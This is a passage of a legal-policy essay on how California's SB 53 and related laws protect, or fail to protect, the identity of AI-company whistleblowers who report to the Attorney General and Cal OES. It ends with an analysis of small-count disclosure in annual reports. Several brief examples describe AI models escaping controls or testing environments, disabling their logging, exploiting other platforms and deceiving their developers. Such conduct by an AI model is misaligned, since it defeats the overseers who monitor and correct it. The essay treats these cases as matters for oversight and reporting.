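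### Cal OES's need-to-know rule and its promise

The strictest duty SB 53 places on Cal OES is in section 22757.13(b)(2), which requires the office to restrict "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" to staff with a specific need to know, and to protect the reports from unauthorized access. An official who gave such a report to a journalist or a rival company would violate this section.

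The rule appears in a subdivision about the summaries that large developers file, so it mainly benefits companies, but its wording is broader. An incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. An insider who reported that a model had escaped its controls while the company's own engineers were using it could argue that her report was also "related to internal use." A court might agree, since the Legislature wrote "any reports" where it could have written "the summaries." The argument would fail if only customers were using the model. The rule does not bind the Attorney General, so the same account could get need-to-know treatment at Cal OES but not at the Attorney General's office, where SB 53 directs insiders to report.

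For everyone else who uses the portal, the only specific assurance is the promise of confidentiality on Cal OES's web page. Cal OES does not explain there who will read a report, what officials will do with the reporter's name or how long the confidentiality lasts, and it could change the page at any time.

A promise of this kind has limited legal force. In *San Gabriel Tribune v. Superior Court* (1983), a city had assured a waste disposal company that its financial data would stay confidential, and the California Court of Appeal held that this assurance could not make a public record private. A promise is not essential either, since the court protected the names of people who complained about San Jose's airport even though the city had promised them nothing. The portal's statement does support the official-information privilege. It also helps show that the reporter had a reasonable expectation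 of privacy, which matters under the state constitution.

She could also argue that Cal OES must keep its promise because she relied on it. California courts rarely hold the government to such assurances, and a ruling would come too late if her employer had already learned her name. The privacy law helps her more, because a state agency that uses a form to collect personal information must tell people how it will use the information and what disclosures to other bodies are foreseeable. An insider can read that notice before deciding whether to give her name.

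### Did the Legislature neglect confidentiality?

In Tech Policy Press, about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, criticized the act's treatment of confidentiality. She pointed out that it requires companies to accept anonymous reports from employees, but provides for confidentiality at the state level only for developers' reports to Cal OES. The act mentions a covered employee's confidentiality only once, in limiting what the Attorney General may put in an annual report. Luskin argued that insiders need explicit protection to feel safe coming forward, because reporting can affect their careers, finances and wellbeing. The Institute for Law & AI likewise concluded that the channels to the Attorney General and Cal OES have no anonymity or confidentiality requirements.

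The best reply is that both overlooked existing law. SB 53 sends covered employees to a hotline that already had a confidentiality rule, and the general privacy law applied to both offices long before SB 53. Luskin describes SB 53's text accurately, but that doesn't mean officials are free to name a reporter.

Her practical point still holds. A protection encourages people to report only if they know about it, and an engineer who reads SB 53 will not find either rule there. Frontier developers must notify covered employees of their rights under section 1107.1, but the hotline's confidentiality rule is in a different section and the privacy law is in a different code. A company could therefore comply fully without telling its staff about either. The engineer would then have to work out her legal position from three codes, probably with a lawyer's help, before deciding whether to call.

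Months before the Legislature settled on the existing hotline, Bullock and Arnold (2025) proposed a secure government hotline or office dedicated to AI disclosures, with procedures for receiving, processing, sharing and acting on them. They made the proposal in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to the expert group that Newsom had convened on frontier AI. They argued that handling whistleblowers' information properly might be even more important than protecting them from retaliation. They expected that without a dedicated channel there would be no clear chain of command and officials might ignore critical information.

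Bullock and Arnold presented security mainly as a benefit to companies, whose trade secrets would be less likely to leak. Whistleblowers, they said, would be more confident that someone would use what they disclosed. But the same procedures would also help keep a whistleblower's name secret, because fewer people would have access to it in a small trained office than at a general hotline that refers calls elsewhere. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* also lists creating a reporting process among the key decisions for lawmakers. California took the cheaper option of opening an existing line to new callers, and SB 53 does not prescribe procedures for staffing it or storing callers' disclosures.

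### Stronger rules in other fields

Congress wrote a much stronger rule for people who report securities fraud. Under section 21F of the Securities Exchange Act, added in 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must not disclose information that "could reasonably be expected to reveal the identity of a whistleblower." The same provision exempts that information from the federal public records law. The SEC may share the information with certain other authorities, which must generally keep it confidential too. The ban does not apply when the SEC is required to disclose the information to a defendant in a public proceeding.

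This would matter a great deal to the evaluator, because only six people saw the finding she reported. A rule that protected only her name would let an official describe the finding to the company. The securities rule would require the official to consider whether the description would reveal her identity. That rule would also make the investigation harder, because investigators might have to request every draft of every summary for a year and look for the one missing paragraph themselves instead of asking the company for it.

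California has firm confidentiality rules outside AI. Under section 8547.5 of the Government Code, the State Auditor may not reveal who prompted an investigation of misconduct in state government without that person's express permission, except to a law enforcement agency conducting a criminal investigation. Labor Code section 6309 requires the state's workplace safety agency to keep a complainant's name confidential unless the complainant asks otherwise. A state employee who reports misconduct to the Auditor, or a warehouse worker who reports a blocked fire exit, therefore has a clearer promise of confidentiality than an engineer who reports a catastrophic AI risk to the Attorney General or Cal OES.

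| Rule | What officials must keep secret | How long | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General's hotline | What a caller discloses, including the caller's identity and employer | During the initial review | None stated |
| Information Practices Act | Personal information linked to the reporter | No time limit | Consent, subpoenas, some sharing between agencies and others |
| Workplace safety complaints | The complainant's name | No time limit | The complainant asks otherwise |
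| State Auditor | The identity of the person who prompted the investigation | No time limit | Permission; criminal investigations |
| Federal securities law | Anything that could reasonably reveal the whistleblower | Until the SEC must disclose it to a defendant | Sharing with certain other authorities |

### SB 1047, New York and Illinois

Wiener's previous AI bill, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, treated insiders' complaints differently. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have let the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner publish a complaint, or a summary, if they concluded this would serve the public interest. Before publishing, they would have had to remove anything confidential or exempt under the Public Records Act, along with anything likely to pose an unreasonable risk to public safety.

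That clause gave officials more freedom to publish than SB 53 does, but it also required them to withhold exempt information that the Public Records Act would have let them release. The evaluator's name would probably have qualified for removal, since the courts already let agencies withhold the names of people who complain. Her finding was less protected, because the clause did not expressly require officials to remove details that could identify her indirectly. SB 53 gives officials no express power to publish an insider's complaint, and it does not tell them what to remove if they publish one anyway.

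New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives a reporter's identity even less protection. The text published by the New York State Senate has sections on transparency, reporting and violations, but none on whistleblowers. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces an exemption that closely follows California's for incident reports and assessments of internal use but omits California's third category, reports from covered employees. To withhold an insider's letter, New York officials would have to use the general exemptions in the state's public records law, such as those for personal privacy and law enforcement.

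New York relies instead on its general whistleblower law, which covers contractors as well as employees and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public even when no one has broken the law. It protects against retaliation more broadly than California does, but it restricts employers and does not tell officials how to handle a reporter's name. This gap has practical consequences because New York is soliciting complaints from employees of AI companies that might be skirting state law, as Clark (2026) reported in September in *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out*.

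Illinois enacted its own law in mid-2026, which KPMG describes as based on California's and New York's, with additional requirements. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says all three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Those rules govern what companies must tell the state and the public, so adopting them does not by itself require officials to keep an insider's name secret. Illinois also has a general whistleblower law that, as Bullock and Arnold point out, covers good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers to employees or the public. Like New York's, it protects the insider from her employer but not from an official who reveals her identity.

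## What happens when a report leaves the office that received it?

If the Attorney General or Cal OES sends a report to another part of government, the copy is subject to the disclosure law that governs the recipient, and some of those laws protect it less than California's Public Records Act does. If a company demands the report in a lawsuit, SB 53's exemption does not apply. The state must rely on two privileges in the Evidence Code, which only the state can claim, and a judge will usually weigh the need for secrecy against the company's need for the evidence.

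### Who may receive a copy

Section 22757.13(e), as published by Counsel Stack, lets either office send critical safety incident reports and covered employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies." It does not mention internal-use summaries, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a need to know. In the hypothetical case, the state therefore has clearer authority to share the evaluator's letter than to share the shortened summary she complained about.

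When officials send a report, SB 53 requires them only to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. After doing so, they may still send the report in full. The list does not include the reporter's identity, so an official who followed it closely might black out how a model switched off its logging but leave the signature of the evaluator who reported it.

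SB 53 does not require officials to obtain a promise of secrecy from the recipient when they share a report. The state's general privacy law still binds the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services, and it allows them to share personal information with other agencies only for certain purposes. The simplest way to obey both laws is to remove the reporter's name unless the recipient needs it. But the privacy law does not apply to the Legislature or to federal agencies, so once they have the name, its confidentiality depends on their own rules.

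### Which disclosure law governs each copy

The Public Records Act governs copies held by state agencies and the Governor's office. SB 53 exempts the report itself whichever agency holds it, so a copy at the Department of Technology is also exempt. A memo about the report is a different record. The Governor's office can withhold some correspondence under a separate exemption, but *Marylander v. Superior Court* (2000), a California Court of Appeal opinion by Vogel, notes that this exemption does not cover messages between the Governor and the Governor's staff. An aide's summary of the evaluator's letter might therefore have to pass the balancing test.

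The Legislature has its own, narrower disclosure law, the Legislative Open Records Act. It lets the Legislature withhold records that federal or state law exempts from disclosure, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 9075*. A court would probably apply this exemption to the reports, even though SB 53 exempts them only from the Public Records Act and doesn't mention the Legislature's law. SB 53 is a state law, and the danger of releasing a report does not depend on who holds it. If the court disagreed, the Legislature could still invoke its exemption for correspondence with individual members, or argue that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure.

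A greater risk is that a report ends up in the file on a bill. Under the version of the act in Justia's *2005 California Government Code Sections 9070-9080* (2005), each committee must keep an official file on every bill it considers, including written testimony and background material, and the public may inspect it. If the Attorney General sent the evaluator's report to a committee considering an amendment to SB 53, a staff member might file it as background. The rule on bill files overrides the exemption for members' correspondence, but not the exemption for records that other laws keep secret. The committee could still withhold the report if someone recognized it before the public was given access to the file.

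Copies held by federal agencies come under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and California's exemption has no force there. FOIA recognizes secrecy rules in other laws only if they are federal. A federal agency would have to rely on FOIA's own exemptions, of which three matter most:

- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information, so it mainly protects the company.
- Exemption 6 covers personnel and similar files whose release would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy, which would usually justify removing the reporter's name.
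- Exemption 7(D) covers law enforcement records that could reasonably be expected to reveal a confidential source.

Exemption 7(D) suits an insider best, because it covers details that would identify her as well as her name. A state agency can also be a confidential source under the exemption, so California could ask for confidentiality on its own behalf when it hands over a report. But the exemption applies only to records that an agency compiled for law enforcement, which may exclude a copy held by a federal office that only tests AI models. The source must also have had an express or implied assurance of confidentiality, and in 1993 the US Supreme Court refused to presume that everyone who gives information to the FBI in a criminal investigation has one. California officials could avoid most of this uncertainty by getting a written assurance before they send anything.

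FOIA does not apply to Congress. If "the federal government" includes congressional committees, a report sent to one could not be obtained through a records request. But the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so the reporter would have no remedy if a member read her report aloud during debate.

| Holder of the copy | Disclosure law | Best ground for withholding it | Main weakness |
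|---|---|---|---|
| State agency or Governor's office | Public Records Act | SB 53's exemption | Does not cover memos about the report |
| Legislature | Legislative Open Records Act | Exemption for records that other laws keep secret | SB 53 mentions only the Public Records Act |
| Federal law enforcement agency | FOIA | Confidential source | Requires an assurance of confidentiality |
| Other federal agency | FOIA | Personal privacy | May not cover details that identify the reporter indirectly |
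| Congress | None | Its own rules | The reporter cannot enforce them |

### When sharing a report waives the exemption

An agency does not normally waive a record's exemption by sharing the record with another agency. Disclosing it to the public would waive the exemption, but the Public Records Act's definition of "member of the public" excludes federal, state and local officials who are doing their jobs.

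Public.Law's *Government Code section 7921.505* also expressly excepts disclosures to a "governmental agency that agrees to treat the disclosed material as confidential." Only people whom the head of that agency has authorized in writing may obtain the information.

The exception matters most for the Legislature. The Public Records Act's definition of a state agency leaves the Legislature out, so on a literal reading a state senator is a member of the public. If the Attorney General sent a committee the evaluator's report without conditions, a newspaper could argue that the office had waived the exemption. The office could reply that SB 53 exempts the report from the whole Public Records Act, including the waiver rule, but that reply is weakened because the waiver rule applies "notwithstanding any other law." A court might still find it absurd for officials to lose an exemption by using a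 power that SB 53 gives them. The office can avoid the dispute by having the committee agree to confidentiality first, though SB 53 does not require such an agreement.

### How a company can demand the report in court

*Discovery* is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents and testimony before trial. An AI company could use it to seek an insider's report in two situations. If the Attorney General sued the company for penalties under SB 53, which only the Attorney General can do, the company could demand the report directly from the office. If someone else sued the company, such as the family of a person harmed by its model, the company could subpoena the Attorney General or Cal OES for the report.

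An agency cannot refuse either demand by citing an exemption from the Public Records Act. In *Marylander*, a former hospital executive was sued for allegedly concealing that two hospitals had been overpriced. A state agency had guaranteed the loan that paid for them. He blamed the agency for much of the loss and subpoenaed its memos to the Governor's office. The agency refused, citing the exemption for the Governor's correspondence, and the trial judge agreed.

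The California Court of Appeal reversed. Vogel explained that the Public Records Act opens records to anyone, even the merely curious, whereas a party to a lawsuit has a stronger interest in the evidence. The Act also preserves litigants' discovery rights. An agency that wants to keep a relevant document out of a lawsuit must therefore show that a privilege applies, and for government secrets that is normally section 1040 or 1041 of the Evidence Code.

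Under section 7921.505, disclosing a document in discovery does not waive its exemptions from public disclosure, so the press does not gain a right to it when a litigant obtains it. This offers little reassurance to an insider whose main concern is that her employer will see the report.

### The two privileges

Section 1040 protects *official information*, which Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) defines as information that a public employee acquired in confidence while on duty and that the government has not made public. Section 1041 protects the identity of an *informer*, someone who reported a violation of law in confidence to a suitable official. Under both sections, the privilege is absolute if a federal or state statute forbids disclosure. Otherwise the state must show that the need for confidentiality outweighs the need for disclosure "in the interest of justice."

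An insider's report will probably get only conditional protection, because SB 53's exemption does not forbid disclosure and the general privacy law has an exception for subpoenas. The hotline rule is the best candidate for absolute protection, but it applies only during the initial review of a call, which will usually have ended long before anyone sues.

Only a person authorized by the public body may claim either privilege, so the evaluator could not claim them herself. If an authorized official consented to the release of her name in the lawsuit, the conditional protection would end. She could ask the judge for a protective order or argue that disclosure would violate her constitutional right to privacy, but she would do so without the state's support.

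The agency has to prove that the privilege applies. In *Marylander* the court told the trial judge to consider how important the information was to the executive's case, whether he could get it another way, and how disclosure would affect the work of government. The judge may read the document in private to decide. The judge may not consider the state's interest in winning, so the Attorney General could not withhold the evaluator's letter because a mistake in it would help the company.

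The stakes for the person seeking the evidence also matter. *Michael P. v. Superior Court* (Rylaarsdam, 2001) involved a father whom the police suspected of killing his girlfriend's 21-month-old daughter. He needed the police file to fight for custody of his own child. The juvenile court did not look at the file before refusing to order its release, and the California Court of Appeal told it to review the file in private and weigh each item separately. A year earlier, the Court of Appeal had let a sheriff withhold an entire murder file from two parents who were suing for defamation after the sheriff's department named them as suspects. The court considered a claim for money much weaker than a parent's claim to a child.

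A company facing a civil penalty has mostly money at stake, so its position is closer to that of the parents in the defamation case. Its argument is somewhat better than theirs, because the state would be using its power against the company while withholding part of the evidence. But the company would need the report less. The evaluator's employer already has the drafts of the summary, the test logs and the executive's emails, so it can argue that the summary was not misleading without knowing who complained.

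A judge can also compromise, for example by releasing a document only to the company's lawyers and forbidding them to share it with their client. This would be better for the evaluator than full disclosure, but her safety would depend on lawyers who work for her employer.

### Does section 1041 cover every insider?

Section 1041 fits the evaluator's report to the Attorney General well. She reported to the office that enforces SB 53. Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 1041* requires only that the information "purport" to disclose a violation, so she would not lose the privilege by being wrong about the law. She also did not need to ask for confidentiality. vLex's *Chapter 4*, part of a guide to California evidence law, explains that courts look at the nature of the investigation and ask whether exposing such informants would discourage others from coming forward.

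The section does not naturally cover someone who reports a catastrophic danger that involves no violation of law, even though SB 53 invites covered employees to make such reports. The gap is unlikely to matter in a suit for penalties under SB 53, since the state would need a violation to bring one. It could matter if victims of a disaster sued a company for negligence, because the company might subpoena the Attorney General to find out which employee had predicted the disaster and what they had said.

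The state would then fall back on section 1040. But the guide's companion section on official information, also vLex's *Chapter 4*, says that section 1040 does not cover an informant's identity, and cites the commission that drafted the Evidence Code. A company could therefore argue that neither section protects the name of a person who reports a lawful danger.

The drafters probably left informers out of section 1040 because section 1041 already dealt with them. If so, someone who reports no violation is not an informer in that sense, and her name can be official information under section 1040 if she gave it in confidence. No court appears to have decided this for an AI insider. Until one does, an insider has good reason to mention in her report any violation she honestly believes the danger involves, such as a false statement about risk or a breach of the company's safety framework.

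The other possible gap concerns Cal OES. Section 1041 requires the informer to tell one of the following:

- a law enforcement officer;
- a representative of an agency "charged with the administration or enforcement of the law" that she says someone has violated;
- anyone else, for the purpose of passing the information to one of those two.

A company could argue that telling Cal OES does not count because Cal OES cannot sue under SB 53. But the section refers to "administration or enforcement," and Cal OES administers part of SB 53. It runs the reporting portal, reviews companies' incident reports and, according to the text archived by AGORA, may adopt regulations that let companies satisfy the reporting rules by following equivalent federal ones. A court would probably find this enough if the insider alleged that a company had failed to report an incident. The argument is weaker if she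 alleged a false statement in a published safety framework, because Cal OES has no role in policing those frameworks.

An insider can largely close this gap by asking Cal OES to forward her report to the Attorney General. She would then be giving it to Cal OES "for the purpose of transmittal" to the enforcing office, which section 1041 covers. The portal's promise of confidentiality would also help show that she reported in confidence.

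The portal could be clearer about the limits of that promise. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates power and telephone companies, gave whistleblowers a fuller warning on a web page archived in 2019. Citing sections 1040 and 1041, it said that its staff would honor a request for confidentiality but did "not have final control," because the commission or a court could decide that disclosure was in the public interest. Staff at Cal OES and the Attorney General's office also lack final control over the confidentiality of reports, for the same reason.

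### Details that would reveal the reporter

The contents of a report can identify its author even without a name. Under California law, section 1041 also covers contents that would tend to reveal who made the report.

Lucas (1994) wrote the California Supreme Court's majority opinion in *People v. Hobbs*, the leading case. Police had searched Janet Hobbs's home for stolen property based on what a confidential informant told them. A magistrate questioned the informant in person before issuing the warrant, then sealed the recording and the document describing what the informant had said. The public part of the application mentioned Hobbs only by listing her home among the places where police thought stolen goods were hidden. She did not know the reasons for the search, so she could not challenge them.

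The court held that a judge may seal all or any part of a warrant application if necessary to protect an informant's identity. The trial judge must then do some of the defense's work by reading the sealed material in private and checking it for inconsistencies. The judge may also question the informant, and the defense lawyer may submit written questions. The defense must be allowed to see anything that would not tend to reveal the informant's identity.

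Justice Stanley Mosk dissented and compared the procedure to something out of Kafka. He accepted that the state could hide some of an informant's statements, but not every fact that justified the search. His objection has some force, because a judge who hears only one side may miss what a defense lawyer would notice.

*Hobbs* would help the evaluator most while the state was still investigating, or if the company demanded her original letter. The Attorney General could argue that any accurate description of the missing finding would point to one of six people, and ask the judge to keep the whole letter secret. The case would help her less at trial, because the majority relied on the difference between a challenge to a search and a trial that decides guilt, where the accused has a much stronger claim to the evidence.

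The state also cannot win a case about a deleted finding without mentioning the finding. It could protect the evaluator better by subpoenaing every draft of the summary and building its case on those company documents. Investigators would use her letter to decide where to look, but would not need it as evidence. The company might still guess that someone had reported the deletion.

### If the reporter testifies or sues

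California courts distinguish between an informant who is a material witness and one who "simply points the finger of suspicion," a phrase *Hobbs* quotes from an earlier case. In a criminal case, if an informant is a material witness on the question of guilt, the state must name the informant or the charge will be dismissed. SB 53's penalties are civil, so that rule does not apply directly, but a judge would still consider how much the company needed to question the informant.

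If the documents prove that the executive removed the finding, the evaluator is only the source of the accusation. But she may be the only available witness if the state needs someone to describe a meeting at which the executive explained why. The hearsay rule would usually prevent the state from offering her letter as proof of what was said there, so she would have to testify and the company would learn her name.

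The company might learn the insider's name well before the trial. In the Ninth Circuit's *In re Walsh* (2021), the US Department of Labor had sued an Arizona plastering company for violating wage law, and the company asked for the names of all the workers who had given the department information. The trial judge protected the informants in general but ordered the department to name those who would testify, and to hand over their unredacted statements, before the parties asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. The department wanted to wait until 75 days before trial, and no trial date had been set, but the appeals court declined to intervene. Federal law governed that case, so it does not bind a California judge who applies section 1041, but it suggests that an insider should ask, before agreeing to testify, when the company will learn their name.

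An insider can help the state without becoming a witness, even after a lawsuit begins. In the Ninth Circuit's *In re Perez* (2014), the Department of Labor had collected statements from 400 employees, 350 of them after it sued. The trial judge ruled that those 350 were not protected informants. The Ninth Circuit held that the judge was wrong to focus on the timing.

Attorney-client privilege covers a person's messages to her own lawyer, but not her messages to the state's lawyers. In *Wood v. Superior Court* (2020), a woman who had complained to California's civil rights agency tried to withhold an email she had exchanged with its lawyers. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, those lawyers represented the state, and she had not shown that they also represented her. If an AI company identified the evaluator, it could therefore demand her emails to the Attorney General's lawyers, and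 she could not refuse by claiming attorney-client privilege.

If the company punished her and she sued for retaliation, she could no longer keep her identity secret from the company, because she would have to prove that she made a protected report and that it contributed to the punishment. A court might let her sue under a pseudonym, but that would hide her name only from the public. She might also need the Attorney General's copy of her report to prove what she disclosed and when. Section 1041 allows an informer to identify herself, but the office could still use section 1040 to withhold the rest of its investigation file, even from the person who prompted the investigation.

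## What will the annual reports from 2027 reveal?

The annual reports will probably reveal little beyond a few totals. From 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General and Cal OES each to produce one, but it does not specify any figures that either report must contain. The numbers will also be small. Because there are only a handful of large developers, a detailed table could lead a company to suspect that one of its employees had gone to the state, but a table that hid every small number would give the Legislature almost no information.

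### What each report covers

Section 22757.14(d) of the California Business and Professions Code requires the Attorney General to provide "anonymized and aggregated information." Section 22757.13(g), which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires Cal OES to provide the same kind of information about different things.

| | Attorney General | Cal OES |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Covered employee reports | Critical safety incidents |
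| What counts | Reports the office has reviewed since its last annual report | Incidents the office has reviewed since its last annual report |
| What the office must leave out | Anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, national security or a covered employee's confidentiality, or that another law prohibits | The same, but with no mention of a covered employee's confidentiality |
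| Recipients | Legislature and Governor | Legislature and Governor |

Neither report has to cover the internal-use summaries, although these are probably the records the state receives most often. In the hypothetical case, the evaluator's letter would add one to the Attorney General's count, but the shortened summary she complained about would not appear in either report.

The Attorney General also doesn't have to count letters from employees who are not covered, such as the data center engineer who learned of a false statement about safety testing. Unless the office chooses to mention such letters, the Legislature will see only warnings from people in safety jobs.

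SB 53 does not define "anonymized" or "aggregated." The natural reading is that each office must remove the names of people and companies, then combine the remaining information into totals. CalMatters reads the Cal OES duty this way and concludes that the public will not learn which AI models were involved. But if an office has reviewed only one report, any summary it publishes will describe that report alone.

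### What "reviewed" leaves out

SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to review covered employee reports, and it sets no deadline for review. The annual report's total excludes any employee report that nobody has opened. If the first total were zero, legislators could not tell whether insiders had sent no reports or the office had not opened them.

The Attorney General must refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority for review, and could leave a call out of the count if another agency reviewed it. This should seldom happen to calls alleging a violation of SB 53, since the Attorney General enforces that law. It could easily happen to a call about a danger that involves no violation of law, which the office might pass to Cal OES. Cal OES would not have to count the call either, unless it described a critical safety incident.

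The count is also based on the date of review. If the evaluator wrote in November 2026 and a lawyer read her letter in February 2027, it might not appear until the report for the following year. That delay makes the figures less useful to the Legislature, but it gives the evaluator a little protection because her employer could not match a rise in the count to a particular month or even year.

Cal OES counts incidents, while the Attorney General counts reports. If three people told Cal OES about the same event, it would count as one incident, or as none if the event fell short of the legal definition. Cal OES must review what developers send but can choose whether to review reports from the public, so some real incidents may go uncounted.

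Cal OES could therefore accurately report that it reviewed no critical safety incidents in 2026. Pho reported that, according to state officials, the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold. Yet in November California's governor cited "dozens of recent incidents where AI models escaped testing environments" and said the models had exploited weaknesses in other companies' platforms. Someone who read only the annual report might conclude that 2026 had few incidents.

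### What the two offices must leave out

The Attorney General must omit any information, not only names, that "would compromise" the confidentiality of a covered employee. For example, if only six people saw a draft containing a finding that is missing from the final version, and an accurate description of the finding would point to them, the office should leave it out.

SB 53's wording is weaker than the federal rule on securities whistleblowers, which covers anything that could reasonably be expected to reveal who they are. An official could decide that a detail might expose the evaluator but probably wouldn't, and publish it. However, SB 53 doesn't require the Attorney General to publish any particular detail, so a cautious official can leave out whatever seems risky. How well the report protects the evaluator will depend mostly on the official's judgment.

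Cal OES has no matching instruction, even though insiders can use its public portal. But it must still anonymize its report and leave out anything other laws prohibit it from disclosing, including personal information protected by the state's general privacy law, so it almost certainly could not publish an insider's name or job title.

A count is harder to classify. Suppose Cal OES wrote that it had reviewed two incidents involving internal use of a model, one reported by a developer and one by a member of the public. That sentence contains no personal information in the ordinary sense. But outsiders rarely see how a company uses its models internally, so the second report probably came from an insider. The company where the incident happened would also know that it hadn't filed that report itself. An express duty to protect insiders would have given Cal OES a reason to notice this problem.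 Cal OES has no such duty, but it can still avoid the problem by not saying who reported each incident.

Neither office has to disclose that it has left information out of its annual report. By contrast, SB 53 requires a developer that redacts its published safety framework to describe and justify the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. A short annual report might therefore mean that there was little to report or that the office left most of it out.

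### When the reports are due and who can read them

The Attorney General and Cal OES must produce their reports "beginning January 1, 2027, and annually thereafter." The section that sets the Attorney General's duty also requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions "on or before January 1, 2027." Courts usually presume that the Legislature means different things when it uses different words, so the Attorney General could argue that a first report in June 2027 would be on time.

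In the state's public index of agency reports, the Legislative Data Center reads the statute more strictly. Its entries *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* and *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* list January 1, 2027, as the due date for both reports. This reading is sensible, but an index doesn't determine what the statute means.

The Attorney General's office can meet a January 1 deadline when a law clearly sets one. Another statute requires it to report by that date each year on the cases it handles for the agencies that license doctors, contractors and other professionals. The latest edition, *Attorney General’s Annual Report on Accusations Prosecuted for Department of Consumer Affairs* (2026), is dated January 1, 2026.

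As of early December 2026, neither office appears to have published or announced a first report under SB 53. The *Reports to the Legislature* page on the Cal OES website is a likely place for that office's report to appear.

Although SB 53 names only the Legislature and the Governor as recipients, the public will be able to read both reports. Each goes to the Legislature under *Government Code section 9795*, which works as follows:

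- The agency files the report electronically with the Senate's secretary, the Assembly's chief clerk and the Legislative Counsel, who is the Legislature's lawyer.
- It sends every legislator a summary of no more than one page. Legislators receive the full report only if they ask for it.
- Each house records in its journal that the report has arrived, and the Legislative Counsel adds it to a public list.
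- The agency posts the full report on its own website.

The Assembly also passes reports to the committees that deal with their subjects. Its *Record of State and Local Agency Reports Received* shows, for example, that a report on sexual harassment at California State University went to the committees on public safety and higher education.

AI companies can download the Attorney General's report the day it appears, so the office has to write it assuming that the employer of every insider counted in the report will read it closely.

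SB 53 sets no end date for these two reports, and the state's index already lists due dates up to 2038. Section 10231.5 of the California Government Code requires any bill that makes a state agency report to the Legislature to include an expiry date, generally about four years away. The lack of one is good for oversight because a long series will be more informative than a single year, though it also gives companies more figures to compare.

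### How a small count could expose an insider

Brookings, in *What is California’s AI safety law*, estimated that about five to eight companies fall under the law. Suppose there are six large developers, and the Attorney General has reviewed three covered employee reports, one of them from the evaluator. The office publishes this hypothetical table:

| Subject of the report | Number reviewed |
|---|---|
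| False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | 1 |
| Failure to follow a published safety framework | 2 |
| Danger that breaks no law | 0 |
| Total | 3 |

The table names no person or company, so most readers can't tell which of the six developers the 1 in the first row refers to. But the executive who removed the evaluator's finding knows that his company sent the state a summary that someone might call misleading, so he may suspect that the 1 refers to his company.

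A rough calculation shows how much he could learn. Suppose that before seeing the table, he thought there was a 20% chance that someone had reported the deletion. Suppose also that each of the other five companies had a 5% chance of prompting a report on the same subject, that no company prompted more than one, and that the Attorney General has reviewed every report. A count of one could then arise in two ways:

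- His company prompted the report and the other five did not. The probability is 0.20 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.155.
- His company did not prompt a report and exactly one of the other five did. The probability is 0.80 × 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 0.163.

The chance that the report concerns his company is now 0.155 ÷ (0.155 + 0.163), or about 49%, more than double his estimate before he saw the one digit in the public table. If he had started at 50%, he would now be at about 79%.

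Under the same assumptions, a count of two would raise his suspicion from 20% to about 70%, because it is unlikely that two of the other companies both prompted such a report. Additional reports hide an insider only if they come from companies that were likely to produce them anyway.

The table does not show which of the six people who saw the draft wrote to the state, but it gives the executive a reason to start looking. Publishing only the total of three would be safer, because as far as he could tell, all three reports might concern different problems at other companies.

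A 0 in the first row would also have been informative. If the executive believed that the office reviewed reports promptly, he would conclude that nobody had reported him. This would protect the evaluator from suspicion for a while, but it might encourage him to delete the next finding. The evaluator would learn that the office had not yet reviewed her letter or had put it in a different category.

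These inferences are less of a concern for most incidents that Cal OES will count. Most kinds of incident require actual harm, and journalists would probably learn of it long before the annual report came out. The exception is a model that deceives its developer, which can happen without anyone outside the company noticing. A count of one in that category could be news to the public, and it could also help identify the few people who knew.

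### Hiding small numbers

Statistical agencies often deal with this problem by *suppressing* small counts, which means replacing them with a blank or a range. California's health agencies commonly hide counts from 1 to 10 in public tables so that nobody can identify, say, the only patient with a rare disease in a small county.

Under that rule, the Attorney General would have to hide the 1, the 2 and the total of 3 in the hypothetical table, but the zero would remain. If the office prints zeros but hides counts from 1 to 10, every blank means that at least one person made a report. The executive would still learn that someone had complained about misleading statements, though not how many people had.

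To prevent this, the office would have to treat zero as a small number and print "0–10" in every row. This would protect the insider as well as a table can. But legislators could not tell whether AI insiders had never used the hotline or had sent it ten warnings of catastrophe. With six companies, the range might stay the same for years.

Hiding only some of the numbers can fail because readers can subtract the printed ones from the total. If the office hid the 1 in the first row but printed the 2, the 0 and the total of 3, anyone could work out that 3 − 2 − 0 = 1. Health agencies guard against this by hiding a second number, so that readers can't work out the first from the total.

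Readers could also isolate a single report by subtracting one year's total from the next. If the 2027 annual report gave a total of three since the law took effect and the 2028 annual report gave a total of four, the difference would be one report that the office reviewed in the second year. The office would create the same problem if it gave ranges in the first year and then published a detailed table covering both years.

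A company can also subtract the reports it already knows about from a published total. If the total were two and an employee of one developer had publicly described her report to the Attorney General, every company could subtract hers and isolate the other. No rule about table design can fully prevent this, because the Attorney General cannot know what each company knows. The safest approach is to publish few categories, keep them the same every year and avoid running totals.

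### Reporting in Britain and the United States

Other whistleblowing schemes publish much more, partly because their laws require it and partly because they receive more reports.

Since 2017, British law has required most regulators to which workers can report wrongdoing to publish an annual account of those reports. The account must give the number of reports that appear to qualify for legal protection and fall within the regulator's remit, and the number on which the regulator decided to take further action. It must also summarize that action and explain how the reports affected the regulator's work, without identifying a worker or an employer.

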